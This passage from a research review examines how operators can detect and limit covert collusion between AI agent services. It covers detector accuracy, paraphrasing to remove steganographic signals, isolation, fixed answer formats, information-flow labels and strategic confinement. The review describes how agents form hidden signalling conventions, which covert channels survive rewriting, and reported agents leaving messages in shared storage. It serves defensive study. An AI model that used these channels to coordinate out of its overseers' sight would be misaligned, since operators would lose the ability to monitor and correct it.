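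or about one in 50. A thousand pairs isn't many, since 46 services already form 1,035.

The next table shows the same calculation for Mohsin and Rahman's probes, again assuming that 1 group in 1,000 colludes. The instruction probe is the stronger one, and it mostly detects what is in the prompt.

| Detector | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
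| Instruction probe | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Instruction probe, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% |
| Decision probe | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Decision probe, stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 19% |

A stricter threshold makes each alarm much more credible but misses more colluders. A threshold set on one task can also give more false alarms than intended on another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review without adjusting it, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. They recommend resetting the threshold using records of honest behavior on the new task, which doesn't require any examples of collusion.

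A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. When two independent detectors like the one in the first example both flag a pair, the pair is colluding about 27% of the time, and when three do, the figure is 87%. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 2%. Two monitors that are built on the same model and read the same messages may well make the same mistakes, for the same reason that copies of a testing service miss the same faults.

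An operator would do better to use two tests in sequence before shutting anything down. For example, a monitor that uses little compute could pick out 51 pairs from 1,000, and the operator could then run the replay test on those 51. A low replay score wouldn't rule out collusion, because a pair that colludes through shared incentives would also score low.

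## How much hidden signalling does paraphrasing remove?

An operator can also disrupt hidden signals without identifying the senders. It can use a paraphraser that doesn't know the secret convention to reword every message before delivery, so that a convention based on the original wording stops working. Because this applies to every service, the operator doesn't have to rely on a detector to flag suspicious messages. However, the paraphraser also rewords honest messages and may distort some of them.

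In tests so far, paraphrasing has removed anywhere from almost all of the hidden signal to almost none. Much of the difference comes from where the signal was and whether the agents had a chance to adapt to the paraphrasing.

### What rewording can't reach

Motwani and colleagues proved that an ideal paraphraser limits hidden signalling to the entropy of the message's meaning. Their proof treats writing as two steps, in which the sender first picks what to say and then how to say it. An ideal paraphraser replaces the sender's wording with its own, so the receiver can learn about the sender only from the meaning.

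Denamganaï restates the limit in a form that also counts what the operator gains. Let *Y* be the secret, *Z* the original message, Π(*Z*) the reworded one, *M* the meaning, and *X* whatever everyone already knows about the task. Then

*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; Π(*Z*) | *X*) + the part that rewording removes

*I*(*Y*; Π(*Z*) | *X*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *X*)

The left side of the first line is everything the original message reveals about the secret. The part that survives paraphrasing is at most *H*(*M* | *X*), which measures how much freedom the sender has over the meaning once the task is given.

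An operator can reduce a service's freedom to choose what it reports. When a testing service could report any one of four equally serious faults, its choice could carry 2 bits past an ideal paraphraser. If the operator tells it to report the oldest fault, and someone checks that it does, the service has no choice left and can't send those 2 bits.

The amount of hidden signalling that survives paraphrasing can be below or above this limit. Motwani and colleagues expect real senders to fall short of it, partly because the same words can have two meanings. A receiver that reads "she has wings" can't be sure whether the writer means a bird or a metaphor. But real paraphrasers are imperfect too, and if one keeps the order of the points or an unusual technical term, part of the signal in the wording also gets through.

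### Three bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information survives a real paraphraser. The paper addresses the worry that a single model might hide steps of its own reasoning in its text, but its test resembles the prisoners' problem. A program hid random bits in a language model's answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer, and another program tried to recover the bits.

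In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and a weaker model paraphrased them. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker paraphraser deliberately, because one that can decode a hidden message might also preserve it. They wanted a model that could reword text well but was too weak to decode the message.

Before paraphrasing, some of the six schemes tested hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, the amount that got through was almost always less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That figure assumes that the paraphraser sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and that developers penalise odd-looking answers. Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of answers to maths problems, but it reduced scores on general instructions by 8%.

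At that rate, 1,000 messages of one kilobyte each could still carry

1,000 × 3 = 3,000 bits = 375 bytes

which is about 60 words of plain text. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that so little capacity would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for reasoning, since working through a hard problem takes a lot of text. Coordination can take much less. Naming one of four connections, as the senders did in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, needs 2 bits, so 3,000 bits would be enough to do it 1,500 times. A testing service could ask a release service to wave a change through with a single bit.

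The average also conceals how the bits arrive. Roger and Greenblatt counted how often a hidden message came through perfectly, then converted that share *f* into a capacity for messages of *n* bits:

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

If a 30-bit message arrives intact one time in 20, the estimated capacity *C* is about 1.2 bits per answer. That is well below 2 bits, yet on average one answer in 20 delivers all 30 bits. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that the formula underestimates the true capacity, because it assumes damaged messages carry no information.

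### Why the figure doesn't carry over

The figure of 3 bits comes from testing six schemes on two sets of questions with models from 2023. Roger and Greenblatt thought it could be too high for other cases, because their schemes could call language models without limit and both sides agreed on the details beforehand, which may be more than real agents could manage. They also thought it could be too low, because an advanced model with a long training run might find methods that people would miss.

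They also assumed that a developer trains the paraphraser after finalizing the model it guards against, so they left out schemes that exploit the weaknesses of one particular paraphraser. Services that exchange messages through the same paraphraser for months could discover such weaknesses, especially if they get feedback on whether their partner understood.

Some text is also hard to reword. If an expert model illustrates a point with an unusual example, a weaker paraphraser may not find an equally good replacement. In a program, two commands can sometimes be swapped without effect, but knowing when can take a deep understanding of the code. This matters for the software company, whose coding service mostly sends programs. Roger and Greenblatt suggest strict coding standards and penalties for text that is hard to paraphrase. Both would limit the sender's choices before the text reaches the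 paraphraser.

Weak paraphrasers may become harder to use as the strongest models improve. A model too weak to read the hidden signals may eventually be too weak to rewrite the messages without damaging them. A stronger paraphraser would do less damage, but if it runs on the same model as the services, it may share their signalling conventions. The operator would then have to check the paraphraser too.

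### Signals that survive

Short signals proved harder to remove than long ones. *Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, tested an overseer and a paraphraser together on question-answering and coding tasks. The combination reduced larger hidden messages, but not reliably, and it didn't reliably stop one-bit messages. The sender and receiver improved their strategies together through a single learning process, which gave them more help than two separate services would normally have.

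Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, compared signals carried by keywords with signals carried by the ideas in a model's written reasoning. They tested four open-weight models on maths and science questions, using a paraphraser meant to keep the content and change the words. Signals in ideas survived paraphrasing better in all eight combinations of model and subject. On maths problems, for example, GPT-OSS-120B recovered 54% of the messages hidden in ideas and 18% of those hidden in keywords.

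They then told the paraphraser which kind of idea carried the signal and asked it to remove ideas of that kind. For the science questions, the table shows the share of hidden messages that arrived complete.

| Model | Keywords, ordinary paraphraser | Ideas, ordinary paraphraser | Ideas, paraphraser aimed at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82% | 92% | 20% |
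| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 76% | 89% | 20% |

Aiming the paraphraser at the right idea cut the success rate by 58 to 72 percentage points. Hidden messages still got through more often than guessing would explain. They averaged between four and five bits, so guessing would recover only around one in 20. An operator usually won't know which idea to aim at, and Zhou and May tested this defence with only one kind of idea and one set of questions.

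Paraphrasing, the ordinary defence, left most of the signals in the first column intact, even though they were in the wording, which a paraphraser should destroy. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of paraphraser. When Zhou and May had MiMo reword the other models' maths reasoning, recovery of the signals in ideas rose by 29 points for Qwen and fell by 38 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A good result with one paraphraser is therefore weak evidence that another will work.

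### Agents that learn through the paraphraser

In these studies, the two sides mostly either had a scheme before paraphrasing began or had outside help in finding one. Dineen and colleagues tested what happens when agents must form a convention from experience while a paraphraser rewrites their messages. They used their security-incident task, with Sol as both sender and receiver. A third Sol agent rewrote each message, seeing only the message and the public report.

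Paraphrasing was first tested on conventions that ten pairs had already established. The receivers kept their histories but received reworded updates. Their accuracy fell from 98.8% (158 of 160 decisions) to 45% (72 of 160), compared with 25% for guessing. If the errors are spread evenly, the information in each update fell from about 1.9 bits to about 0.14. Taken alone, this result suggests that paraphrasing removes more than nine-tenths of the signal.

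They then started three new pairs whose updates were rewritten from the first round onward. Each had a matching pair that faced the same sequence of findings but whose updates were not rewritten. The table shows correct decisions in the final 16 checks after 60 rounds.

| Pair | No rewriting | Rewriting from the start | Rewriting, receiver's history removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
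| 2 | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 6 |

The three pairs whose messages were paraphrased reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. At round 20 they were behind the matching pairs without a paraphraser, so paraphrasing slowed them down, but all three ended with a working channel. The receivers needed their histories to read it, as they did without a paraphraser. The agents adapted without knowing about the rewriting, and the senders never saw the reworded messages.

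By the same calculation as before, these accuracies correspond to about 0.8 to 1.3 bits per update. The example updates that Dineen and colleagues print, which come from a game without rewriting, are a little over 100 characters long. If the reworded updates were similar in length, the channel carried about 7 to 12 bits per kilobyte, two to four times the figure from 2023. The comparison is rough because one number comes from short updates and the other from long answers, but it shows why an operator shouldn't assume that the channel carries only 3 bits per kilobyte.

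The experiment shows that agents can learn to communicate through this paraphraser, but three pairs are too few to estimate reliably how often they would. Although all three pairs succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as about 30%. Each pair's accuracy is also uncertain because it was measured with only 16 checks.

### Errors in the rewriting

The paraphraser also changed facts. In 45 of the 160 rewritten updates from the established pairs, it described logs as under active review when the original described them only as available or awaiting review. In the three games with rewriting throughout, Dineen and colleagues found 74 more such additions. A customer who reads such an update may wait for the result of a review that nobody has started.

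These errors make the results harder to interpret, because changing the facts can destroy a signal carried by the meaning, which a faithful paraphraser would have left intact. Dineen and colleagues therefore looked at the 28 updates from the established pairs where the original kept to the public report and the rewrite kept the original's facts. The receiver got all 28 right before rewriting and 12 (43%) afterwards. This is close to the overall rate of 45%, so changed facts don't seem to be the main cause of the damage to established conventions.

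In the games with rewriting throughout, only 10 of the 48 final checks met the same standard. The receivers got nine of those ten right with their histories and two without. Some of the signal therefore seems to survive a faithful rewrite as well, although ten checks is a small sample and the receivers had learned partly from earlier updates that contained errors. A regular error could even help the agents if the paraphraser made it more often in updates about one finding than about another.

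### Can the paraphraser rewrite only suspicious messages?

Rewriting only the messages that a detector flags would leave most honest ones unchanged. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this approach in *STEGOGUARD-LM* on answers from two small open-weight models. When they rewrote every answer, only 1 of 104 messages hidden in word choices could still be recovered in full. When they rewrote only the flagged answers, with the detector set to raise few false alarms, 103 of the 104 got through. The rewriting worked equally well in both cases, but the detector rarely flagged the answers that needed it.

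A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also changed 35 of 104 clean answers, about a third. An operator that rewrites only flagged messages needs a detector that recognises the signalling convention in use, and paraphrasing was attractive because it avoided that need. Rewriting every message requires no detector, but then every honest message depends on the paraphraser's accuracy.

In a small pilot, Dimgba and Williams also varied the rewriting at random, so that a sender couldn't rely on it staying the same, but they found no lasting benefit. The sender could only choose from a fixed list of methods, so the result is weak evidence about agents that learn as they go.

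### What would a fair test of a paraphraser need?

A fair test has to give the agents a chance to adapt. The paraphraser should run from the first message, and the agents should get the same feedback they would get in use. The test also has to be long enough. Dineen and colleagues' agents looked much less successful at round 20 than at round 60, so a short trial would have made the defence look more effective than it was. Finally, the test needs many pairs of agents. If one pair in ten could form a channel, a researcher would have to test 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one do so.

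Dimgba and Williams warn that useful information can leak even when complete messages are blocked. Suppose a receiver gets each bit of an eight-bit message right 90% of the time, independently. It recovers the whole message only 43% of the time, but it still gains more than 4 of the 8 bits of information on average. When one bit is enough to do harm, a test should report how much the receiver learns about the secret.

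Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap compares what the receiver learns from a message with what an auditor learns from it, so it can't measure how much hidden signalling a paraphraser removes. They note in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that a paraphraser can narrow the gap either by reducing what the receiver learns or by making the message clearer to the auditor. The paraphrasers they trained narrowed it on a coin-flip task. But if the gap narrows only because the auditor learns more, the receiver may still have everything it needs. That helps an operator who wants to catch the agents, but not one who relies on the paraphraser to keep the secret from the receiver.

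The test also needs a separate check that paraphrasing preserves the facts, both in honest messages and in those carrying a signal. Researchers have to measure signal removal and fact preservation on the same messages, because either is easy to achieve alone. A paraphraser that changes nothing preserves every fact, and one that replaces every update with the same standard reply removes the signal but also the facts.

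## What does isolating the services prevent, and what does it cost?

Paraphrasing changes the messages that pass between services but leaves the paths open. Isolation removes or narrows those paths, including shared storage and memory. The idea is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to use another person's program without letting it leak the data it was given.

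### Lampson's bill

A customer gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that someone else owns, and wants the work done without the owner seeing the data. Lampson pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which at least produces wrong results.

Some leaks are easy to foresee. The service might save the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. But the owner also has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service can encode information in the amount. If any price from £100.00 to £102.55 would look plausible, the service can choose among 256 amounts and send 8 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. If the owner has another program running on the same computer, the service can also signal to it by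 varying how heavily it loads the machine.

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak information, but he considered a ban on such calls impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined.

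For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into them. For example, the customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job, as with a purchase order. Where this is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. A designer should therefore remove each channel or, failing that, reduce its capacity as far as the system's use allows. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

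### Separate storage and credentials

If each service has its own storage and login, one service can't leave a file where another will find it. Sharing has practical benefits, though. OpenAI's agents turned a shared package store into a message board, but the company used that store partly to make installing software more reliable.

Separate logins aren't enough to prevent coordination if services can still write to a shared store. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents were leaving messages in the store again. Making a store read-only would close the most direct path, but the operator would then have to add everything the services need. A smaller path might remain. Lampson's note describes a method, which he credits to A.G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, by which a service could leak data through files it can only read.

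OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach. High-risk jobs get no direct internet access, and other research jobs can fetch live pages only case by case, so some work will take longer or become impossible.

Operators can also keep passwords away from the services. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the password and carries out permitted requests. At the software company, the release service could ask the intermediary to publish a change, so it would have no password to lend to the coding service. This stops services from borrowing one another's permissions, but they can still exchange signals in their ordinary messages.

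*IsolateGPT* (2024) tested a stricter design, which gives each app its own model and memory and sends all exchanges through a central hub. In the 1,598 test attacks, an app tried to take over another app or steal data. In a comparison system where the apps shared everything, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% got as far as a request for the user's permission, which always came with a warning.

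Those attacks could succeed only if the user agreed, so the protection depends on people reading the warnings. Users also have to approve many honest exchanges of free text, unless they have given standing permission, and they may start approving requests without reading them. The test covered hostile apps attacking honest ones. The hub warns about requests that don't fit its own plan for the task, so two coordinating services could avoid the warnings by making only requests that fit.

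### Clearing memory between tasks

Experiments with language models give some support to Lampson's rule against memory. When Dineen and colleagues removed the receiver's interaction history, the receiver could no longer read the sender's signals. Clearing memory also limits how long a harmful influence can last. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a planted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong at either time.

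It is hard to judge how much this protection helps. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests threats that build up across sessions.

Clearing a service's history doesn't remove what its model learned in training, so services can still converge on focal points. It also leaves information in the work itself, such as comments that earlier coding runs wrote in the program. The software company could delete those comments, but its engineers need them too. Zhou and Zhang add that a helper agent may continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a saved result may remain available after permission to see its source has ended. The operator therefore has to clear helpers and saved results as well.

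Isolating the services stops them from learning from experience. A coding service with no history may try the same failed repair every morning. An engineer could write it a short list of known faults, which would preserve the most useful lessons but take up the engineer's time.

### Fixed answer formats

An approval service that can answer only yes or no passes at most one bit per call, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 calls, which is 125 bytes or about 20 words of plain text. If the service normally approves 95% of changes and keeps to that rate to avoid attention, the limit falls to about 0.29 bits per call, or 286 bits for 1,000 calls.

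These limits hold only if the service controls nothing but its answer. If it can also choose which of eight seconds to reply in, the delay can carry another 3 bits, three times as much as the answer. If five changes are waiting and the service can decide them in any order, the order can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. The company can prevent both by fixing the order and releasing answers on a schedule, but this delays urgent repairs.

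The table applies fixed formats to the whole company. It assumes 200 tests and a coding service that can describe a change as one of 16 kinds.

| Message | Ordinary form | Fixed form | Limit in fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing to coding | names of failed tests (up to 200 bits) | number of failed tests | 7.7 bits |
| Testing to release | written report | pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Coding to release | written note | kind of change | 4 bits |
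| Release to coding | decision with reasons | yes or no | 1 bit |
| Coding to testing | the changed program | no useful fixed form | depends on the program |

The method stops working in the last row. The coding service can write a program in many equally good ways, and the company can't replace the program with a yes or no because the program is what the service is supposed to produce.

The limits in the other rows have drawbacks too. A coding service that learns only that three tests failed has to guess which ones, and a refusal without reasons doesn't help it write a better change. Letting the release service choose from eight standard reasons when it refuses would raise its limit from 1 bit to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per call. That may be worthwhile for the company, since most of the added information is useful.

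Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank answer formats by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text has no fixed limit. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check some emails for a meeting request. A separate model that can't use any tools reads the emails and answers yes or no. A stranger who hides instructions in an email can then influence the assistant's decision by only one bit. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their experiments because most of the test tasks didn't need it, so their results don't measure its drawbacks.

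### Labels that follow the data

Storage rules control who can open a file, but not what happens to its contents afterwards. Information-flow labels stay with the data. A confidentiality label lists who may read an item, and anything made from two items can go only to readers allowed to see both. For example, if readers A, B and C may see one document, and B, C and D may see another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and mixing trusted with untrusted data makes the result untrusted.

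An ordinary program, separate from the language model, checks these labels before the agent acts. Under Costa and colleagues' two main rules, an agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data hasn't influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

At the software company, only the testing service may read the tests. A test report draws on the tests, so under a strict reading of the label, no other service may see the report. The company has to make an exception, which it can limit to a pass or fail result. Labels are useful here because they make the designers decide where restricted information may leave and in what form.

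Costa and colleagues tested this approach on 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. An ordinary agent quickly becomes useless under such rules, because reading one untrusted email makes its whole conversation untrusted. Their system, FIDES, stores untrusted text where the planning model can refer to it without reading it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

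| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks lower FIDES's score by between 4.5 and 16.2 points, compared with running FIDES without them. Replacing an ordinary unprotected agent with FIDES lowers the score much more, from 16 points in office work to 46 in banking. No attack on FIDES with its checks succeeded once Costa and colleagues had corrected the benchmark's mistaken verdicts, compared with 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent.

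The loss is probably smaller with current models. When FIDES used OpenAI's o1, a newer model trained to reason at length, it completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some loss will remain however good the model is, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted.

Labels give weaker protection against collusion than against outside attackers. Costa and colleagues assume that the language models are trustworthy and the danger comes from planted text. Their checks also cover only direct flows of data. An agent that has read a secret can still reveal something about it by choosing which permitted action to take first. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule that would stop this, but it would practically bar an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret, so the testing service could never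 report a result.

### Labels that get lost between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by building a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a defence that separates a planning model from a second model that reads untrusted data. Text that one agent had correctly treated as untrusted became part of the next agent's instructions, and that agent obeyed it. The system was insecure even though each agent followed its own rules.

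The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. In tests with five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the remedy. It therefore prevented few additional attacks in this benchmark. Its main advantage is closing a gap that a determined attacker could target. Agents completed fewer tasks with it, though the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

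The software company should likewise pass the coding service's note to the release service as data, never as an instruction. This would keep the note from taking control of an honest release service, but it wouldn't stop one that is disposed to cooperate, because that service can find a signal in data just as easily.

### Strategic confinement

All these measures limit how much information services can exchange. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that this may not limit the harm they can do. He returns to Lampson's bill and treats the service and its owner as strategic, meaning each can reason about what the other knows and wants. Both know which fact about a customer would be most damaging, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. Because that fact is a focal point, they don't need to discuss which one to send, and the bill only has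 to carry a one-bit answer.

Suppose a customer's record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts. Disclosing one of them would do 90 units of harm, and disclosing the other 999 would do 10 units in total. If a faulty program leaks one fact at random, the average harm is 0.1 units. A strategic service with a channel of the same capacity would leak the most harmful fact and do 90 units of harm, 900 times the average for the random leak.

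A single bit can also trigger a joint action. The coding service might have a harmful change ready and submit it only when the release service is willing to let it through. If both understand that refusing a plainly harmless change means "send it next", the release service can give the signal with one refusal. Even if the company limits the release service to 1,000 bits over 1,000 calls, the plan needs only one bit.

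Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as data compression, with shared knowledge serving as the codebook, but says that the description misses the danger, which is that the services choose what to keep according to how much damage it can do. He acknowledges that researchers on quantitative information flow already measure leaks by their value to an adversary. In their models, though, the analyst specifies in advance what the adversary values. Strategic services can look for the most damaging fact themselves, and it may be one the analyst hasn't thought of.

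### When does a limit on leakage limit harm?

According to Schroeder de Witt, a designer who relies on a leakage limit to prevent harm must also establish at least one of these conditions:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The services don't share enough knowledge to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could send.

The company can meet the condition about the sender by putting an ordinary program at the narrow point. For example, a script could run the tests and report pass or fail, with no language model deciding what to report. This resembles Lampson's purchase order, because the service no longer controls what goes into the channel. But a script can't detect that a faster checkout page also stores customers' addresses unless somebody has written a test for that.

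The condition about shared knowledge is harder to establish, since models learn from much of the same text. But the services must also know when an answer is a signal, as well as agree on which fact is harmful. If the release service refuses 5% of changes for honest reasons, it will produce about 50 ordinary refusals in 1,000 calls, and the coding service has to recognise the one meant as a signal. The agents that Dineen and colleagues studied often needed many rounds of feedback to establish much simpler conventions. Schroeder de Witt therefore describes what could happen in the worst case. He doesn't estimate how often real services would coordinate this way, and he reports no experiment of his own.

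Limiting capacity works well when the harm requires a lot of information. Copying a one-megabyte program through yes-or-no answers would take at least eight million calls. It works badly for a single damaging fact, even if the capacity is just below the fact's entropy. Suppose the fact is equally likely to be true or false, so its entropy is 1 bit. A noisy yes-or-no channel with a capacity of half a bit can still give the right answer 89% of the time. At a tenth of a bit, it can be right 68% of the time, and repeating the signal increases the accuracy. The limit must therefore be close to zero and cover the whole period in which the fact matters. Schroeder de Witt similarly writes that such cases call for removing the channel rather than reducing it.

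A leakage limit does still guarantee something. Let *L*(*a*, *x*) be the harm, never less than zero, when the receiver takes action *a* and the secret is *x*. Without a signal, the most harmful single action does on average

*L*₀ = maxₐ Σₓ *p*(*x*) *L*(*a*, *x*)

If the receiver first sees a signal *y* that can take *K* values, the most it can do is

Σᵧ maxₐ Σₓ *p*(*x*, *y*) *L*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *K* × *L*₀

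because *p*(*x*, *y*) is never larger than *p*(*x*). One bit has two values, so it can at most double the average harm that was possible without it.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because *L*₀ includes reckless actions that a careful service would avoid. Suppose the release service misses a serious fault in one change out of 100, and each bad release costs £1 million. A coding service that submits bad changes blindly will almost certainly fail on its first attempt, and the company will shut it down, so the average loss is about £10,000. If a one-bit signal before each submission indicates whether a fault would be missed, the coding service can submit bad changes only when they will get through, and good ones otherwise. Over 1,000 changes, it gets ten bad ones through on average, which costs £10 million. The signals increase the loss mainly by letting the service avoid failed attempts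 that could expose it.

The inequality also suggests limiting the harm the services can do without a signal. If that harm is small, a few bits can't make it much worse.

### Do better overseers gain as much?

As models improve, overseers can use them to read messages more closely and find more channels. Schroeder de Witt expects this to help less than one might hope. Overseers mainly get better at watching, probing and narrowing channels, while the services get better at building channels and choosing what to send. He argues that narrowing a channel may not reduce the harm. He adds that the services gain these abilities from the same training that makes them useful, since planning, writing software and understanding others all help with coordination.

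An investigator can test a service by posing as a partner and seeing whether it responds to an invitation to collude. This method of oversight could stop working if services learn to verify one another's identity secretly, because the investigator could no longer pass as one of them.

This reply is persuasive about measures that act on channels but not about oversight in general. A better overseer can find the fault in a bad change before release, notice harm sooner or design a safer approval process. These improvements help limit outcomes, as Schroeder de Witt himself recommends. He accepts that detecting the effects of collusion could help if an overseer sees them in time. Without measurements, his argument can't settle whether the services or the overseers gain more.

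### Limiting what joint action can achieve

Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should work out which joint actions the services could still take with whatever communication remains, and limit the worst result. At the software company, the most dangerous actions are those that staff can't undo. The company could release each change to 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, then wait a day before releasing it to the rest. If a bad change costs £5 per customer and staff notice it within that day, the loss is £5,000 instead of £500,000, no matter how the services coordinated it. The other 99,000 customers wait a day longer for every improvement, including security fixes.

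A cap on deletions has to apply to the services' combined total. If each of the three may delete 100 customer records a day, together they can delete 300. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a record of past actions and a budget, and refuses combinations of actions that the operator has prohibited. Its guarantee holds only if the restrictions are adequate and the system decides requests one at a time. If two services each request a deletion when only one remains in the budget, a program that checks both requests at once could approve both. Handling requests one by one prevents this but can create a queue.

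The company can also tie each approval to one exact operation. In another design that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and the program holding the password carries out only an operation that matches it, so approval for one change can't authorise a different one. Approvals should also expire, because the facts they were based on can change while an operation waits.

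Approval is safer when its evidence comes from a source the services can't influence. The release service normally relies on a note from the coding service and a report from the testing service, so those two can mislead it together. The company could add an inspection by an engineer who chooses what to examine. If the engineer catches 80% of the bad changes that all three services have agreed to pass, the inspection and the trial on 1,000 customers together reduce the average loss from an attempted bad release to £1,000.

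That figure depends on someone noticing the damage within a day. A slow page would quickly draw complaints, but customers wouldn't see that the company was storing their addresses. To prevent this kind of harm, the company would do better to keep the coding service away from real customer data altogether, even though some faults appear only with real data.

Schroeder de Witt also wants designers to consider incentives and shared knowledge. The company could score its services on the faults that customers report later, so that services no longer benefit from passing bad changes. It could change which service reviews which work, and withhold the reviewer's identity until the work is finished. He acknowledges that tools for controlling shared knowledge are much less developed than those for controlling access. Services also need some shared knowledge to do their jobs. For example, a release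 service that knew nothing about how the company writes software would refuse many good changes.
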